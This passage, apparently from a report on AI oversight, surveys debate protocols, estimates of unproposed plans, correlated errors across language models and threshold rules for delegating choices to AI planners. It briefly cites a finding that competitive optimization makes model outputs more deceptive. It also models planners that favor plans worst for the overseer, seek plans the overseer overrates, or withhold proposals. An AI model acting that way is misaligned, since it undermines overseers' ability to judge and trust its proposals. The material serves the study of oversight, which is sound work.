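Collina and colleagues tested whether an average of several AI systems' answers can match a person better than the best single system. In one experiment, a language model with a prompt about everyday common sense stood in for the user and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The AI systems were the same model with 100 different rewordings of the prompt. The best weighted average had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single system. A second experiment used people's average movie ratings to represent the user's interests, and the weighted average reduced the error by about 71%. Giving every system equal weight worked poorly, and for the movies it did worse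 than the best single system. In a third experiment, using a public opinion survey, weighted averages of nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any single model did.

These results are encouraging but don't establish the condition. In the ethics experiment, the systems used rewordings of the simulated user's own prompt, which makes a good match more likely. A follow-up with more varied prompts, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results. More seriously, the experiments measured average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error. An average of AI systems can match a person on nearly every question and still be badly wrong about an important plan.

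Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to five or six AIs. The user did better than the theorem's bound in all but a few results, which matched it exactly. Adding a second AI helped noticeably in most of the games. The calculations used tables of numbers, with no language models choosing what to say. The theory assumes that the AIs reach an equilibrium, which may be too hard to compute, and that the user draws the right conclusions from what they say.

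Competition may also change how AI systems communicate. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) cites an earlier finding by El and Zou that optimizing language models for competitive success makes their output more deceptive as well as more effective. The deception matters little when the manager can add up the points, but a lot when the overseer has to rely on the planners' arguments.

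### Debates about plans

The overseer often can't compare two plans by adding up points. For example, a manager may have to choose between two ways of reorganizing a hospital ward, or decide whether a plan could ever overload a building's wiring. In such cases, the planner and the challenger can argue while the overseer judges.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems, each trying to win, take turns arguing about a claim, and a person decides who won. As Collina and colleagues explain, the hope is that honesty is the best strategy because refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

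Debate can turn a claim about many cases into a claim about one. Suppose the planner says no pattern of use will overload the wiring. The overseer can't check every pattern, but the challenger can name one, such as running the heaters, the elevator and the kitchen at the same time. The overseer then adds up the load for that pattern.

The planner might answer that the building has a controller that can switch off some of the heaters. The claim is now that *for every* pattern of use, *there is* a controller setting that keeps the load safe. The challenger chooses the pattern, the planner chooses the setting, and the overseer checks that one combination. In longer claims too, the challenger chooses wherever "for every" appears, and the planner chooses wherever "there is" appears.

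The claim that a plan is the best also has this form: for every rival plan, there is a reason it isn't better. If the challenger proposes A, C and D for 95 points, the planner can reply that these repairs take 11 days. The manager only has to check that sum. In a dispute about how to reorganize a large program, the challenger might propose a simpler design, and the planner might name a task that this design can't handle. The overseer then only has to judge whether the design can handle that task.

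Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both sides argue perfectly, an overseer who can only do efficient checks can correctly judge any claim in PSPACE. This large class, which interactive proofs also cover, includes claims with a long series of "for every" and "there is". The result assumes ideal debaters, but a real challenger may need an enormous search to find the overloading pattern, if there is one. If the challenger misses it, the overseer may accept a false claim, just as the manager may accept B, C and D when no challenger has found A and B.

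### Arguments too tangled to judge

A debater can also win with an argument that nobody can refute. Suppose the planner defends a bad plan with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The challenger may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step. If the overseer checks one step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. An honest planner with a sound argument of 1,000 steps would look the same. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

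Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two remedies. In one, *doubly-efficient debate*, one side writes out a calculation step by step, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The overseer judges only that step. The protocol limits the honest debater's work as well as the overseer's, so an honest debater can win even against an opponent with far more computing power. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole calculation. The method therefore suits a plan whose value follows from a long but routine series of judgments. It helps less when the conclusion came from intuition or a search that nobody can retrace.

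Their later method is *prover-estimator debate*. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. If the prover objects to one of these probabilities, the two continue the debate on that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator could say that each of the 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is only 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion even though nobody has found the bad step.

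The same arithmetic shows the method's main limitation. If each step had a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 90% chance. The outcome depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate, which is probably too small for anyone to judge. The guarantee therefore covers only claims with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities shift slightly. A planner whose argument is sound but unstable will lose unless it finds a stable one.

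A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with human judges. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judges couldn't read. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that a program checked against the story, so the judges had some facts to rely on. Debates about plans are often about what will happen, which a program can't check in this way.

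### One proposal at a time or side by side

A rival proposal can change how people judge a plan, even without a debate. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, 9 of them broken, so it had 31 usable pieces. People who saw only one set offered about $33 if it was the smaller and $23 if it was the larger. People who saw both offered about $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

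People who see only one set easily notice broken pieces but have little idea whether 24 pieces is a lot. When they see both sets, they can tell that the larger one contains everything in the smaller one and more. In 2023, Andrew Vonasch and colleagues repeated Hsee's experiments and got mostly the same results.

An overseer who reviews one plan at a time can make the same mistake. A plan to do three of the four repairs may sound better than a plan to do two, especially if the manager counts the problems that remain. The points are harder to overlook when the manager compares repairs B, C and D with repairs A and B. A challenger can therefore help by showing the manager what to compare, even if the planner already knew of the challenger's plan.

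Hsee and Jiao Zhang later found that people who compare options side by side can give too much weight to differences that will hardly matter to them afterward. For example, a 5% difference in floor space between two ward layouts is obvious on paper, but the nurses might never notice it. The overseer can reduce this risk by deciding what matters before seeing the proposals.

If the overseer only picks the better plan in each pair, without scoring the plans, there may be no best plan to find. Suppose a manager ranks three plans by cost, speed and safety, and prefers whichever plan is better on more of these criteria:

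| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Y | Z | X |
| Safety | Z | X | Y |

Plan X beats plan Y on cost and safety, Y beats plan Z on cost and speed, and Z beats X on speed and safety. Whichever plan the manager adopts, another beats it on two of the three criteria, so the winner depends on when the challenges stop.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, discusses a standard for AI systems that avoids this problem. A policy, which may choose among answers at random, meets the standard if it wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. Choosing X, Y or Z with equal probability meets it, if a tie counts as half a win. But a policy that meets the standard may not have the highest value. If Z prevents a serious accident while X and Y only save a little time and money, the manager should choose Z every time.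 The comparisons can't show this, because they record which plan is better on each criterion but not by how much.

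## What a set of proposals says about plans nobody proposed

When an overseer asks many planners for a plan, or asks one planner many times, how often the answers repeat gives some information about the plans nobody proposed. If twenty proposals are all different, the next one will probably be different too, whereas a new plan seems unlikely if all twenty are the same. Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next proposal will be new, but the estimate is reliable only if the proposals are independent, and proposals from AI systems often aren't.

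### Counting the plans that appear once

Suppose the manager in the repair example asks for twenty plans and gets eight different ones:

| Plan | Value | Times proposed |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | 81 | 6 |
| A and C | 74 | 4 |
| A and D | 71 | 3 |
| B and C | 60 | 2 |
| B and D | 57 | 2 |
| A alone | 50 | 1 |
| C and D | 45 | 1 |
| B alone | 36 | 1 |

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next proposal is a new plan is the number of plans that appear exactly once, divided by the number of proposals. Here it is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. If we set aside each of the twenty proposals in turn and look for the same plan among the other nineteen, we find no match for three of them. So 15% of the proposals are new compared with the other nineteen, and the twenty-first will be compared with twenty, which is nearly the same test. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published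 the method in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center.

An estimate from twenty proposals is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee whose margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of proposals. At 95% confidence, the margin is at least 47 percentage points for 20 proposals and at least 2 for 10,000. Typical errors are smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst case. The manager would get an estimate of zero if every plan had appeared at least twice, but other plans could still be missing. If planners propose a certain plan 5% of the time, twenty independent proposals have a 36% chance of missing it.

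The overseer also has to decide when two plans are the same. That is easy for lists of repairs, but two layouts for a hospital ward may differ only in the position of a door. If the overseer counts these layouts as different plans, more plans appear only once and the estimate rises.

### A new plan may not be a better one

Twelve plans fit the manager's budget, including the plan to do nothing. The twenty proposals left out four of them: A and B together, C alone, D alone, and no repairs. Of those four, only A and B together would beat the 81 points the manager already has, and we can't tell from the estimate how much of the 15% belongs to that plan.

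The estimate does limit the chance of an improvement, because a better plan has to be new. In *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, de Amorim (2026) uses this limit to decide when to stop rerunning a program that sorts data into groups and sometimes gets stuck on a poor answer. He combines it with a symmetry argument. If 21 runs are independent and use the same method, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one has at most a 1 in 21 chance of beating all the others. This is an average over all the ways the first 20 runs could have gone, so the chance is higher if those runs were unlucky.

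By the same argument, improvements become rare as runs add up. After 20 runs that missed the optimum, someone would need at least 35 more before expecting one more improvement.

These limits apply to the chance of an improvement but not to its size. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to estimate both. Their program searches for short instructions that make a language model do a task better. It estimates how many instructions it has missed from those it has found only once or twice. It then plots the value gained so far and extends the curve to cover the missed instructions. When they tested these forecasts on searches they had already run, the errors were negligible up to eight instructions ahead.

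The formula Spangher and colleagues use to estimate the number of missing items is designed to err on the low side. With three plans that appeared once and two that appeared twice, it gives (3 × 2) ÷ (2 × 3) = 1 missing plan, though the manager is missing four. The researchers also couldn't rule out a rare instruction with an unusually large effect. They tried to model such extreme values directly, but the model failed.

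### What a language model hasn't named yet

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how much of nine language models' knowledge was missing from their answers. In one test, they repeatedly asked each model to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against sources such as Wikipedia and merged different names for the same theorem. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but GPT-4o's estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064. The estimate also depends on how sharply the number of theorems falls from those named once to those named several times. The fall was sharper for GPT-4o, which suggests that it had more theorems left to name.

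Li and colleagues tested the method by using a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions were close, but they covered at most three times as many further answers as were used to make them. The totals above cover 100 times as many, so they are less certain.

A test with human diseases shows how misleading an estimate from one planner can be. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, listed 763 diseases, and the method estimated that it could list no more. Llama 3 70B listed 1,777, so Qwen's list was missing at least 1,014. The estimate may have been right about what Qwen would list if asked the same question again, but it didn't account for diseases that Qwen never lists.

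The differences were even larger when Li and colleagues asked the models 1,000 times to invent a dream job. Gemini 1.5 Flash came up with three kinds of job, and the method estimated its total at ten. A small Llama model came up with 770 kinds. An overseer who had consulted only Gemini might have concluded that hardly any other options existed. These models are now old, but the same problem can arise with any planner that favors a few answers.

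### Estimating the best value from repeated runs

Another method uses only the values of the plans. Suppose a delivery company has a *heuristic*, a search method that usually finds good plans but doesn't guarantee the best one. The company runs it from many random starting points to find a short delivery round. The results vary, but none can be shorter than the shortest possible round. A statistician can therefore fit a curve to the results and use its lower end to estimate the length of the shortest possible round.

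The usual choice is the Weibull distribution, because the best results of large samples tend to follow it when there is a limit they can't pass. Under this distribution, the share of results that are at most x kilometers long is

1 − e^(−((x − a) ÷ b)^c).

The statistician estimates a, b and c from the results. The curve begins at a, so a is the estimate of the shortest possible round. The spread of the results is b, and the shape of the curve is c.

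The formula also gives an interval for the optimum. At x = a + b, it equals 1 − 1/e, or 63%, whatever the value of c. Each run therefore has a 37% chance of being more than b above the optimum, and the probability that ten independent runs all do so is e^(−10), or 0.005%. If the best of ten rounds is 512 km long and b is 20 km, the optimum almost certainly lies between 492 and 512 km. *Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems* (Golden and Alt, 1979) describes procedures for computing such intervals from independent heuristic solutions.

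A confidence of 99.995% from ten runs is implausibly high. The calculation treats b as known, but the statistician has to estimate it from a few results. If b is really 60 km, the optimum could be as low as 452 km. The curve may also have the wrong shape.

Derigs (1985), in *Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization*, calls the lower end of such an interval a statistical lower bound. The optimum is at or above it with a stated probability, such as 95%, whereas it is always at or above a proven lower bound. Derigs also discusses using statistical bounds in a search by cases, to discard cases that probably don't contain a better plan. That saves work, but the result is no longer a proof.

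The method can also fail completely if the heuristic always misses the best plan. Suppose a heuristic for the repair problem always adds the shortest remaining repair that fits. It picks C and D in either order, then B, and gets 81 points every time. After 100 runs, the results have no spread and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. Both suggest that 81 is the best possible value, although A and B would give 86. *Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems* describes fitting the curve after deleting repeated results, but that would leave only one result here.

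Uzsoy, Rardin and Giddings (2014) reviewed several decades of these methods and their weaknesses. The methods are most useful when the estimated optimum is far better than any plan found so far, because the overseer then has a reason to keep searching. When the estimate is close to the best plan found, the search may have succeeded, or every run may have missed the same better plans.

### Different planners with the same blind spots

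Asking several AI systems for plans could help an overseer find options that one system would miss, but only if the systems don't all miss the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

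Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since two unrelated models may both choose a wrong option that is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by estimating how attractive each wrong answer is to other models. Whatever the cause, an overseer who asks a second model will often get the same mistake again.

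Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

For example, suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, they would agree about 41% of the time: 36% on right answers and 5% on wrong ones. If they agree 60% of the time, the measure is (0.60 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41), or about 0.32. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. An AI judge may therefore undervalue the unusual proposal that the overseer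 most needs.

Comparing models in pairs can understate how often all of them are wrong on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on 3.3% of questions. A standard calculation from their average pairwise correlation had predicted 0.11%.

This kind of overlap can make a search look finished when it isn't. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If all the models give the same wrong answer to a question, no answer appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero even though the right answer is missing.

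Copying has the same effect. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which each new item comes from a huge set and repeats at least once before the next new item appears. Suppose planners copy one another in this way, so that each plan appears either two or three times in a row, with equal probability. The next proposal is then new about 40% of the time. But at most two plans in the list can appear only once, so after 1,000 proposals the estimate is at most 0.2%.

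### How alike are open-ended answers?

Planning is usually more open-ended than a multiple-choice test. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. A program converted the responses to lists of numbers and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

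These figures are less striking against a suitable baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two responses to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. There is still some real convergence, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. But neither paper has a usable set of human responses for comparison, so nobody knows whether people's responses would vary more.

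Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. In 80.5% of them, time was a river. The rest formed a long tail that included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. A long tail is encouraging for an overseer because asking again may eventually produce one of the rarer ideas.

### Getting more varied proposals

Changing the request is easy, but it may change the wording of the answers more than the ideas in them. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how many independent ways the responses varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labeling model could classify, but the share of responses the model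 couldn't classify roughly doubled. An overseer who tries this should count the different plans, because twenty differently worded proposals may contain only four different plans.

Asking for a list may work better. Of the 37 comparisons in the time metaphors, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once. Most of those responses came from five models, so the models may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues also got more theorems when they used clearer instructions, longer lists, and a setting that makes the model's word choice more random.

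Buying models from several companies seems to reduce shared mistakes only a little. After accounting for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) over 62 tasks between the error patterns of the two best models in the study, a Claude and a Gemini, while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. An overseer should therefore measure how much models' mistakes overlap on past tasks instead of judging by which company made them.

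Adding people may bring more variety than adding another AI system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Under a standard formula, n forecasters count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) independent ones. Three models therefore count as about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the correlation between different small models was 0.59, so thirty answers counted as only 1.65 independent ones.

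This formula applies to averaging estimates, so it can understate the benefit for an overseer who can check each plan and keep the best. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, but they would still help an overseer who could tell they were right.

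### When to stop asking

Even if better plans probably exist, looking for them may take more effort than they are worth. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when to stop searching if each option takes effort to inspect and the searcher can return to earlier ones. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) explains his rule, under which the overseer reviews plans until one reaches a value z, where the expected improvement from one more review exactly equals the effort it takes.

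Suppose the value of each proposal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a review costs 2 points. The chance that the next plan is worth more than z is (100 − z) ÷ 100, and a plan that beats z does so by (100 − z) ÷ 2 on average. Multiplying these gives

(100 − z)² ÷ 200 = 2,

so z = 80. An overseer whose best plan is worth 70 can expect to gain 4.5 points from another review and should continue. With a plan worth 85, the expected gain is only about 1.1, so the overseer should stop. If reviews cost 8 points, z falls to 60.

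The overseer needs five reviews on average to find a plan worth at least 80. Those reviews cost 10 points in total, and the accepted plan is worth 90 on average, so the net value is 80. The value of z depends on the overseer's costs and expectations, but the thresholds in the next section also have to influence a self-interested planner.

When planners differ, each has its own z, and the overseer should ask the planner with the highest z first. In Weitzman's example, option A costs 15 to inspect and is equally likely to be worth 55 or 100. Option B costs 20 to inspect and has a 20% chance of being worth 240, but is otherwise worth nothing. A is cheaper and worth more on average, but its z is 70 and B's is 140. Inspecting B first, and A only if B turns out worthless, yields an average of 78 after costs. Inspecting A first and then B yields 75, because A's cost is paid even when B succeeds.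 For the same reason, it can make sense to ask an unconventional planner first, even if most of its plans are bad.

The rule assumes that the overseer knows how likely each value is and that the plans' values are independent. Under the assumptions above, ten plans in a row would all be worth less than 80 only 11% of the time, so such a run is some evidence that those assumptions are too optimistic. If plans' values are correlated, each disappointing plan also lowers the expected value of similar ones. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding a nearly optimal rule can require an impractical number of past examples when values are correlated.

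An overseer who doesn't know the probabilities can sometimes still put an upper limit on the expected gain from another proposal. In the repair example, the best of the twenty proposals is worth 81 and the proven bound is 94, so no plan can add more than 13 points. With an estimated 15% chance of a new plan, the expected gain is at most 15% of 13, or 1.95 points. If a review subtracts 2 points, the manager should stop, even though A and B would have added 5. The decision is close, because the limit would be 2.6 points if four plans had appeared only once instead of three. The 15% estimate applies only to another proposal from the same planners. For a planner that works differently, the manager knows only that the gain can't exceed 13 points.

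## Accepting any plan above a threshold

If the manager in the repair example announces that any plan worth at least 75 points is acceptable, the planner can propose B, C and D, and the manager may lose the 5 extra points that A and B would have added. An overseer's loss depends on the threshold and on which plans the planner prefers.

### Simon's alternative to choosing the best

In 1955 Herbert Simon criticized the standard theory of rational choice, in which people list all their options, work out the consequences of each and pick the best. Simon thought that nobody has the information or computing power to do this. He proposed that people instead set an *aspiration level*, look at options one at a time and take the first one that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide on a price and accept the first offer that meets it. The aspiration level rises when people find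 good options easily and falls when they have trouble finding them.

A year later Simon called this *satisficing*. He described an imaginary animal that can see only a few steps ahead as it searches for food. It has to reach food before its reserves run out, but it gains nothing from taking the best route. A very simple rule can keep it alive if food is common enough, so whether a rule is sensible depends on the environment as well as the animal.

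Simon also proposed setting a separate threshold for each goal when the goals have no common scale. A hospital choosing a ward layout can set thresholds for walking distance, privacy and cost without deciding how many meters of walking a little more privacy is worth. The difficulty of comparing these goals returns if several layouts pass or none does.

### Turning down something better

Economists often explain satisficing as a way to save effort. Weitzman's rule for when to stop asking for proposals is an example. A person who follows it is still maximizing expected value, with the effort of asking subtracted.

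In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), the philosopher Michael Slote went further, arguing that it can be rational to turn down a better option even when choosing it requires no extra sacrifice. One of his examples is a person who declines an afternoon snack he would enjoy because he is fine as he is. Responding to an earlier version of the argument in 1984, Philip Pettit had objected that if you agree one option is better and can have it without giving anything up, you have a reason to take it and none to take the worse one. David Schmidtz later took a middle position. He thought settling for enough makes sense for one goal among many, because the time you save can go to the others, but not when you are choosing between two options and one is plainly better.

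Slote's example is persuasive partly because we can imagine why the person might decline the snack, such as a dislike of overindulgence. But if he has such a reason, the snack may not have been the better option for him. Such reasons are harder to imagine in the repair example. A manager who sees both plans has no reason to choose the one worth 81 points over the one worth 86 if the points include everything the manager cares about. If they don't, the manager should probably correct the points.

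Slote and Pettit disagree about cases where a better option is available, but an overseer who sees only one proposal has no better plan to choose. The overseer also has a reason to set a threshold that is unrelated to effort or contentment, because the threshold affects which plan the planner proposes.

### A regulator who sees only one merger

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies this effect. In its main model, as in the models of competing planners, the overseer can check the proposal but can't see the other plans or pay for a better one. The overseer announces in advance which plans it will accept, and the planner picks its own favorite among those.

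Their original motivation was the regulation of mergers. Suppose a company could merge with either of two rivals:

| Merger | Company's gain | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first rival | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| With the second rival | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A regulator who wants the largest total might approve any merger with a positive total. The company then proposes the first merger, which earns it more. If the regulator instead blocks every merger that harms customers, the company has to propose the second, and the total rises from 6 to 8. The regulator gets a better result by applying a standard that differs from its own goal. But if the first merger is the only one possible, a regulator using the stricter standard blocks it and gives up the total of 6.

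Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best rule of this kind is a threshold. When plans would give the planner the same gain, accepting any one of them tempts the planner away from other plans equally strongly. The overseer should therefore accept the ones that are worth most to the overseer and reject the rest.

The threshold should be higher than the point where a plan barely benefits the overseer. If an overseer that accepts every beneficial plan raises its threshold slightly, it loses some plans that were worth almost nothing to it. But a planner whose favorite was one of those plans may now have to propose one that is much better for the overseer. Armstrong and Vickers show that the threshold should rise with the planner's gain, because the planner would choose a plan it likes very much over more of the alternatives. The threshold should usually also be higher when the planner has more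 plans to choose from.

The advice can change if the planner has to work to find plans, because a strict rule then gives the planner little reason to search. Armstrong and Vickers find that the overseer may do better in this case by accepting some plans that are slightly bad for it.

Companies seem to use high thresholds. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) cites a survey in which American firms demanded returns on new investments that were much higher than the cost of capital. The paper suggests that firms may do this to get better proposals from their divisions. Firms may also set high thresholds because they expect their divisions' forecasts to be too optimistic.

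### Three candidate plans

Kleinberg and Kleinberg use nearly the same model but ask how much the overseer loses by delegating. The planner examines a fixed number of candidate plans and proposes one. They compare the result with what the overseer would get by examining the same candidates directly and choosing the best.

For example, suppose the planner has three candidates, each worth between 0 and 100 points to the overseer, with all values equally likely. An overseer who can see all three and pick the best gets 75 points on average. An overseer who accepts any proposal averages 50 if the planner's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's, and only 25 if the planner always prefers the plan that is worst for the overseer.

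Now suppose the overseer accepts only plans worth at least 50. All three candidates fall short one time in eight, and the overseer then gets nothing. Otherwise, a planner with unrelated preferences proposes a plan worth 75 on average, so the overall average is 7/8 × 75, or about 65.6. A planner that prefers the worst plan proposes the worst one that passes. That plan is worth 75 on average if only one candidate passes, 66.7 if two do and 62.5 if all three do, so the overall average is

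3/8 × 75 + 3/8 × 66.7 + 1/8 × 62.5 = 60.9.

The same calculation for other thresholds gives these averages:

| Threshold | Chance that a candidate passes | Planner with unrelated preferences | Planner that prefers the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 30 | 97% | 63.2 | 52.1 |
| 50 | 88% | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| 80 | 49% | 43.9 | 43.6 |
| 90 | 27% | 25.7 | 25.7 |

A threshold of 50 is close to the best choice for either kind of planner. It also makes the planner's preferences matter much less. Without a threshold, the overseer averages 25 points less with the second planner than with the first, but with a threshold of 50, the difference is less than 5. Setting the threshold too high also lowers the overseer's average. At 90, it is almost the same as with the worst planner and no threshold.

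A planner that has no preference about which plan the overseer adopts might examine the candidates one at a time and propose the first that meets the overseer's threshold. This is Simon's satisficing, with the threshold as the aspiration level. The average is again 65.6, because the first plan to pass is equally likely to be worth anything from 50 to 100.

### Why a threshold can secure half

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that with the right threshold, the overseer gets on average at least half of what it would get by examining the candidate plans itself, whichever plans the planner prefers.

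This result comes from *prophet inequalities*, a topic in probability theory. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and must either take the current prize and stop or give it up for good. A prophet, who knows all the prizes in advance, takes the largest. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn proved that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets on average at least half as much as the prophet.

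If we list the candidate plans from the planner's most preferred to its least preferred, the planner proposes the first one that passes the overseer's threshold. The gambler chooses a prize in the same way. Because the gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, the overseer's guarantee holds whatever the planner prefers.

In the proof, the threshold θ is set so that the best candidate has a 50% chance of passing it. A candidate's *excess* is the amount by which it exceeds θ, or zero if it fails to pass.

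- The best candidate is worth at most θ plus the excesses of all the candidates.
- Half the time, at least one candidate passes, and the overseer gets at least θ. This is worth θ ÷ 2 on average.
- If only one candidate passes, the planner has to propose it, so the overseer also gets its excess. For any given candidate, all the others fail at least half the time, because half the time every candidate fails. If the candidates' values are independent, the overseer therefore gets at least half of each candidate's average excess.

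Together, the last two amounts are at least half the sum of θ and the average excesses, and the best candidate's average value is no more than that full sum.

In the three-candidate example, θ is 79.4 and each candidate's average excess is 2.1. The proof therefore guarantees an average of at least half of 79.4 + 6.4, or 42.9 points. The true averages are slightly higher, at 44.8 for the planner with unrelated preferences and 44.4 for the one that prefers the worst plan. Both are well below the averages with a threshold of 50. The proof's guarantee holds for any distribution of values, but its threshold can be far from the best for a particular distribution.

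No rule can guarantee more than half of the ideal in every case. Suppose the planner always has an ordinary plan worth 1 point, has a 1% chance of also having a plan worth 100, and prefers the ordinary plan. An overseer who could see both would get 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 on average. If the overseer accepts the ordinary plan, the planner always proposes it, and the overseer gets 1. If the overseer accepts only the better plan, it gets 100 points 1% of the time, which also averages 1. Kleinberg and Kleinberg use a more elaborate example of this kind to show that their bound can't be improved. The overseer loses about half only because so much of the average comes from a rare and very valuable plan. In the three-candidate example, a threshold of 50 gets the overseer at least 81% of the ideal.

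The guarantee is higher if the planner's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's. If the candidates also all come from the same continuous distribution, the overseer can secure a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, with a single threshold that the best candidate passes 63% of the time. If the overseer can also see how much the planner gains from its proposal, the guaranteed share approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. To reach this share, the overseer has to set a higher threshold for plans that the planner likes more, as in Armstrong and Vickers's model.

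The basic guarantee of one half doesn't require the overseer to know anything about the planner's preferences. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the planner searched may matter more than knowing how much it gains from its proposal.

### What the overseer has to know

The overseer needs a rough idea of what the best candidate is worth, and this depends on how many candidates the planner has. Suppose the planner's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's. A threshold of 50 suits three candidates, and one of about 75 suits ten. If the overseer gets the number wrong, it loses some of the benefit:

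| Candidates | Average with a threshold of 50 | Average with a threshold of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| 10 | 74.9 | 82.6 |

An overseer who sets a threshold expecting ten candidates when there are only three does barely better than an overseer with no threshold. With an AI planner, the overseer may at least know how long the search ran, which gives some indication of how many candidates there are.

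A rough estimate of the chance that the best candidate passes the threshold can be enough. The same proof works if this chance is some p other than 50%, and it guarantees the overseer at least a share p or 1 − p of the ideal, whichever is smaller. If the chance is between 30% and 70%, for example, the overseer gets at least 30% of the ideal. This guarantee is weak, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

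The proof depends on the candidate plans being independent. An AI system's candidate plans often resemble one another, so if one passes the threshold, several others probably do too. The planner is therefore less likely to have only one acceptable plan, which is the case the proof relies on.

The guarantee covers any disagreement about which plan to adopt, but it also assumes that the planner would rather have some plan accepted than none. The planner in the example that prefers the worst plan still wants the overseer to adopt something. A planner that wants the whole project to fail, gains from delay, or dislikes every plan good enough to pass can propose nothing, and no threshold will help.

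Finally, the overseer has to judge the proposed plan's value correctly. If it makes errors, plans it overrates are more likely to pass, and the planner may deliberately look for such plans. The next section covers this problem and *quantilizers*, which limit how hard a planner searches.

### When the planner pays for the search

In the model so far, examining candidates takes no effort. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also study a planner that has to spend effort to find out whether a plan is feasible. Everyone knows the possible plans, what each would be worth, how likely it is to be feasible and how much effort it takes to find out. The planner investigates some of them and proposes one that turned out to be feasible.

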